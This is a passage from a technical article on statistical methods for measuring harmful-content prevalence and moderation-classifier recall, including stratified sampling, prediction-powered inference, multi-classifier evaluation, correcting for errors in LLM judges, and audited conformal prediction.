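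Suppose that 250 posts in the lowest band contain the coded phrase for selling drugs, each with a score of 0.02, in addition to the existing 200 misses. True recall is then 64%. More than half of all samples of 200 from this band would contain no harmful posts, leaving estimated recall near 81%. A sample containing one would add 426 to the estimated misses and lower estimated recall to 57%. The standard error would be about 335 misses, compared with 209 for a simple random sample of 1,000 passed items, so this allocation would be worse than ignoring the scores.

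To make the total as precise as possible, an operator should give each band labels in proportion to

number of items × √(share harmful × share harmless)

For this traffic, about 79% of the labels should go to the lowest band. Without the coded posts, and assuming ten misses in that band, the figure would be 43%. The operator doesn't know which case applies until reviewers have labelled enough of the band. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes an adaptive version for classes as rare as one in a million, which updates the choice of items as labels arrive. Even an adaptive method needs to keep sampling items that look harmless, or it may never collect the labels that would change its allocation.

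### How platforms measure prevalence

*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) is an early account of combining classifier scores with a small labelled subset. It describes a network that runs hundreds of classifiers on every item, one for each group of policies. The method uses the labelled items to estimate the probability of a violation at each score, then uses those probabilities to estimate prevalence and an upper limit. How to choose the items to label is outside the paper's scope.

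Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes a more recent system that also chooses which items to label. The paper defines prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content on a given day, so each post counts in proportion to its views. Each day, the system draws a random sample from all views, giving widely seen and high-risk content a greater chance of selection. It then corrects for the unequal chances, so an item with a one in 50 chance of selection counts as 50. A language model labels the sample using written policy prompts, which the team checks against a set of trusted labels.

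The system has run daily for over a year and uses one sample to produce separate estimates by country, content age and other categories. Manickavasagam reports production results only in relative terms because the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations is confidential, so outsiders can't check the figures.

Random sampling also has limits at the largest platforms. Meta can estimate only an upper limit for violations that people seldom see, according to its public *prevalence metric* page, which explains how it measures views of violating content. Meta also acknowledges there that its labellers sometimes miss violations and sometimes label acceptable content as violating.

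### Prediction-powered inference

An operator can also combine a random labelled sample with the classifier's scores on all the traffic. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to get valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the model that made the predictions. For prevalence, the estimate is

average score over all traffic + average of (true label − score) over the labelled sample

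where the true label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the classifier's scores are 18 points too high on average, the second term is about −18 points and cancels the error. The expected value of the whole expression is the true prevalence because the average score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A bad classifier can therefore widen the interval but can't bias the estimate.

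*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives two conditions. The labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same distribution, so operators can't use labels from an old test set. The model must also be independent of the labelled sample, so they can't measure the correction on items used to train the classifier. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a variant for operators who need the same few labels for both training and correction.

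With 1,000 labelled items from the running example, the estimated prevalence has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Adding calibrated scores reduces this to 0.28, which is equivalent to labelling about 290 more items. Adding the inflated scores from the balanced benchmark instead raises it to 0.39, making the estimate less precise than using the labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying every score in the formula by a number λ, chosen from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. When λ is zero, the estimate uses the labels alone. For the inflated scores, the best λ is about 0.35, which brings the standard error back to 0.28.

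Prediction-powered inference does little to improve estimates of recall unless the scores distinguish misses from other passed items. To estimate misses, an operator would apply the formula to passed items only. If these all have nearly the same score, the average scores of the labelled and unlabelled items cancel, and the estimate is just the share of harmful items in the labelled sample. Finding two misses in a labelled sample of 1,000 would then still put recall between 53% and 97%.

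### Evaluating several classifiers together

Many teams have several classifiers for the same task, and their disagreements provide extra information. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use this in a method called *semi-supervised model evaluation*, or SSME. Each text becomes a point whose coordinates are the scores from the different classifiers. The method assumes that harmful and harmless texts form two overlapping clouds of points, and fits them as follows:

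1. Give each unlabelled text a provisional label, based on the average of the classifiers' scores. Labelled texts keep their true labels.
2. Estimate the shape and size of each cloud.
3. Use the clouds to recalculate the probability that each unlabelled text is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Draw labels at random from these probabilities, calculate accuracy, ECE or any other measure, and average the results over many draws.

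This resembles pseudo-labelling, but it changes only the estimates, not the classifiers. Shanmugam and colleagues tested it on the CivilComments toxicity data with seven classifiers built on DistilBERT, using 1,000 unlabelled comments and up to 100 labelled ones. The table shows the average error of each estimate in percentage points. The middle row is for a simpler method, which fits a logistic regression to predict the true labels from the classifiers' scores and applies it to the unlabelled comments.

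| Method | Accuracy, 20 labels | Accuracy, 50 | Accuracy, 100 | ECE, 20 labels | ECE, 50 | ECE, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 5.95 | 4.03 | 2.43 | 5.85 | 3.99 | 2.37 |
| Logistic regression | 5.03 | 2.88 | 1.90 | 5.09 | 3.04 | 1.91 |
| SSME | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.14 | 2.35 | 2.26 | 2.19 |

With 20 labels, SSME more than halved the error. With 100, it was barely better than labels alone and slightly worse than the logistic regression. Its error hardly fell with more labels, probably because the 1,000 unlabelled comments outweighed them when the method fitted the clouds.

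SSME also tended to make the classifiers look better than they were, overestimating accuracy and underestimating ECE for six of the seven. For one classifier, the true ECE was 10.6%, but the average estimate was 6.9%. The classifiers' scores had an average correlation of 0.81, so they probably shared many mistakes, and when all seven make the same mistake, it looks like a correct verdict.

The labelled and unlabelled comments came from the same distribution, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave shifts between them to future work. An operator could match the distributions by labelling a random sample of live traffic. But if 1% of the traffic is harmful, 82% of random samples of 20 items and 37% of samples of 100 will contain no harmful items. The method would then have no labelled example of harmful traffic to learn from.

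### Labels from a language-model judge

A language model can label thousands of items for less than people can. Even so, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) found in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* that language-model labelling was too slow and costly to repeat by default for every group in every experiment at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform.

A judge's false positives can also outnumber the misses it is meant to count. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of harmful items and clears 99% of harmless ones. On the 97,220 passed items in the running example, it would label 180 of the 200 misses as harmful, along with about 970 harmless items. Counting all of these items as misses gives 1,150 misses and a recall of 41%, about half the true figure.

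*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures the judge's error rates on items that people have also labelled. It then applies the earlier formula for estimating prevalence from a flag rate to the judge's labels and error rates. With the exact error rates, this gives the correct 200 misses, but it is hard to measure those rates precisely enough. If the judge wrongly labelled 8 of 1,000 harmless test items instead of the expected 10, the formula would give about 420 misses and a recall of 66%. If it wrongly labelled 12, the estimated number of misses would be negative.

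*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares this correction with PPI++. With the correction, a team can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them to evaluate other models without new human labels, provided the rates stay the same. On live traffic, this is the same label-shift assumption, applied to the judge. PPI++ doesn't need the judge's error rates to be stable, but it generally requires new human labels for each model. When the judge can barely tell the classes apart, PPI++ relies mainly on those labels. The error-rate correction magnifies the noise in that case, because it divides by the difference between the judge's recall and false-positive rate, which is close to zero.

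*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "golden set", curated by subject experts, that the company uses to check its labellers, compare language models, improve their prompts and manage policy changes. Such a set can expose a bad judge. But a judge's error rates on a curated set may differ from those on ordinary traffic, so the correction above still needs randomly sampled items.

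Alternatively, people can check the items that the judge labels harmful. In the example, they would review 1,150 items and confirm 180 misses. They would then need to sample the 96,070 items that both models passed. If they found no harmful items in a random sample of 1,000, up to about 350 more misses could remain, so recall would be between 60% and 82%.

### Asking the same judge several times

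Teams sometimes query a judge repeatedly and treat its answers as independent ratings. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this by having seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. The study collected ten ratings per item under three prompts. On a balanced set of 150 items, the ten ratings held only as much information as one or two independent ones.

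The effective number of ratings is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of ratings and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same item. With a correlation of 0.8, ten ratings are worth 1.22 independent ones, and even unlimited ratings are worth only 1.25.

A *latent-class model* treats the true labels as unknown and estimates prevalence and the judge's error rates together from the pattern of ratings. The standard version assumes that an item's ratings are independent given its true label. Zhang and Martinez found that this version's 95% intervals for the judge's false-positive rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. When they included the correlation between ratings in the model, 90% of the intervals on the balanced set contained the true value.

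This version also needs no labels, but it assumes that the judge flags harmful items more often than harmless ones. Without that assumption, the ratings can't distinguish two opposite cases. A judge with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on traffic that is 1% harmful produces the same ratings as a judge with 2% recall and an 80% false-positive rate on traffic that is 99% harmful.

The unlabelled version failed when the gap between the judge's recall and false-positive rate was small. In the 14 settings with a gap below 0.2, its prevalence estimates were off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 2.7 points in the ten settings with a gap above 0.8. In seven settings, all from the harder dataset with the reference answer withheld, the gap was zero or negative and the model ranked items worse than chance. A safety team might face a similar problem when its judge has to apply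 an unfamiliar policy.

Labelling 10% of the items reduced the average prevalence error from 12 points to 2.7 where the gap was positive, and from 27 points to 4.0 in the other seven settings. These gains are somewhat inflated, because Zhang and Martinez chose labelled items with the same mix of classes as the whole set. Where the gap was positive, the labels didn't improve the ranking of individual items. If only prevalence matters and a random labelled sample is available, Zhang and Martinez recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference, which make weaker assumptions.

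### Audited conformal prediction

Target labels can also restore the guarantee that conformal prediction loses after a shift. Leong's attempt to restore it by weighting old calibration items mostly failed. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use new labelled items from the target data instead. For a two-class classifier, their basic method has four steps:

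1. Split the labelled target items at random into two groups.
2. On one group, train an *audit model* to predict whether the original classifier's verdict is right.
3. Turn its prediction into a probability of harm. If the verdict is "harmful" and the audit model gives it a 29% chance of being right, the probability of harm is 0.29. If the verdict is "harmless" with a 99.8% chance of being right, the probability is 0.002.
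4. On the other group, set the conformal cut-off with these probabilities, and use it to build prediction sets for new items.

The labelled items come from the traffic itself, so the overall guarantee holds again, whatever the shift was, as long as the traffic doesn't change further. Ordinary conformal prediction with target labels would also restore the guarantee, but the audit model makes the sets larger where the classifier is unreliable, instead of letting results on easy items offset failures on hard ones. With enough labels and an audit model that learns the true reliability, the probabilities in step 3 are also calibrated on the target data.

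Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 200 to 2,000 labels on tissue images, 10% of them from a new hospital. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but covered too few of the images on which the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of these images without making the prediction sets much larger on average. The main weakness is that a good audit model is hard to train on very few labels, and splitting the sample leaves even fewer. For comparison, Regime-Conditional Verification used a median of 600 labels per repair.

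When harm is rare, an overall guarantee of 90% coverage is of little use, because labelling everything "harmless" would satisfy it. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that guarantees coverage separately for items the audit model rates as reliable and as unreliable, but a harmful item that the classifier confidently labels "harmless" would probably fall in the reliable group.

A guarantee specific to harmful items requires labelled harmful items. Han and colleagues propose a procedure that sets a separate cut-off for each class. For 90% coverage of both classes with 95% confidence, it needs at least 42 labelled items from each class before it can exclude any label. If 1% of traffic is harmful, reviewers would have to label a random sample of about 4,200 items to find 42 harmful ones.
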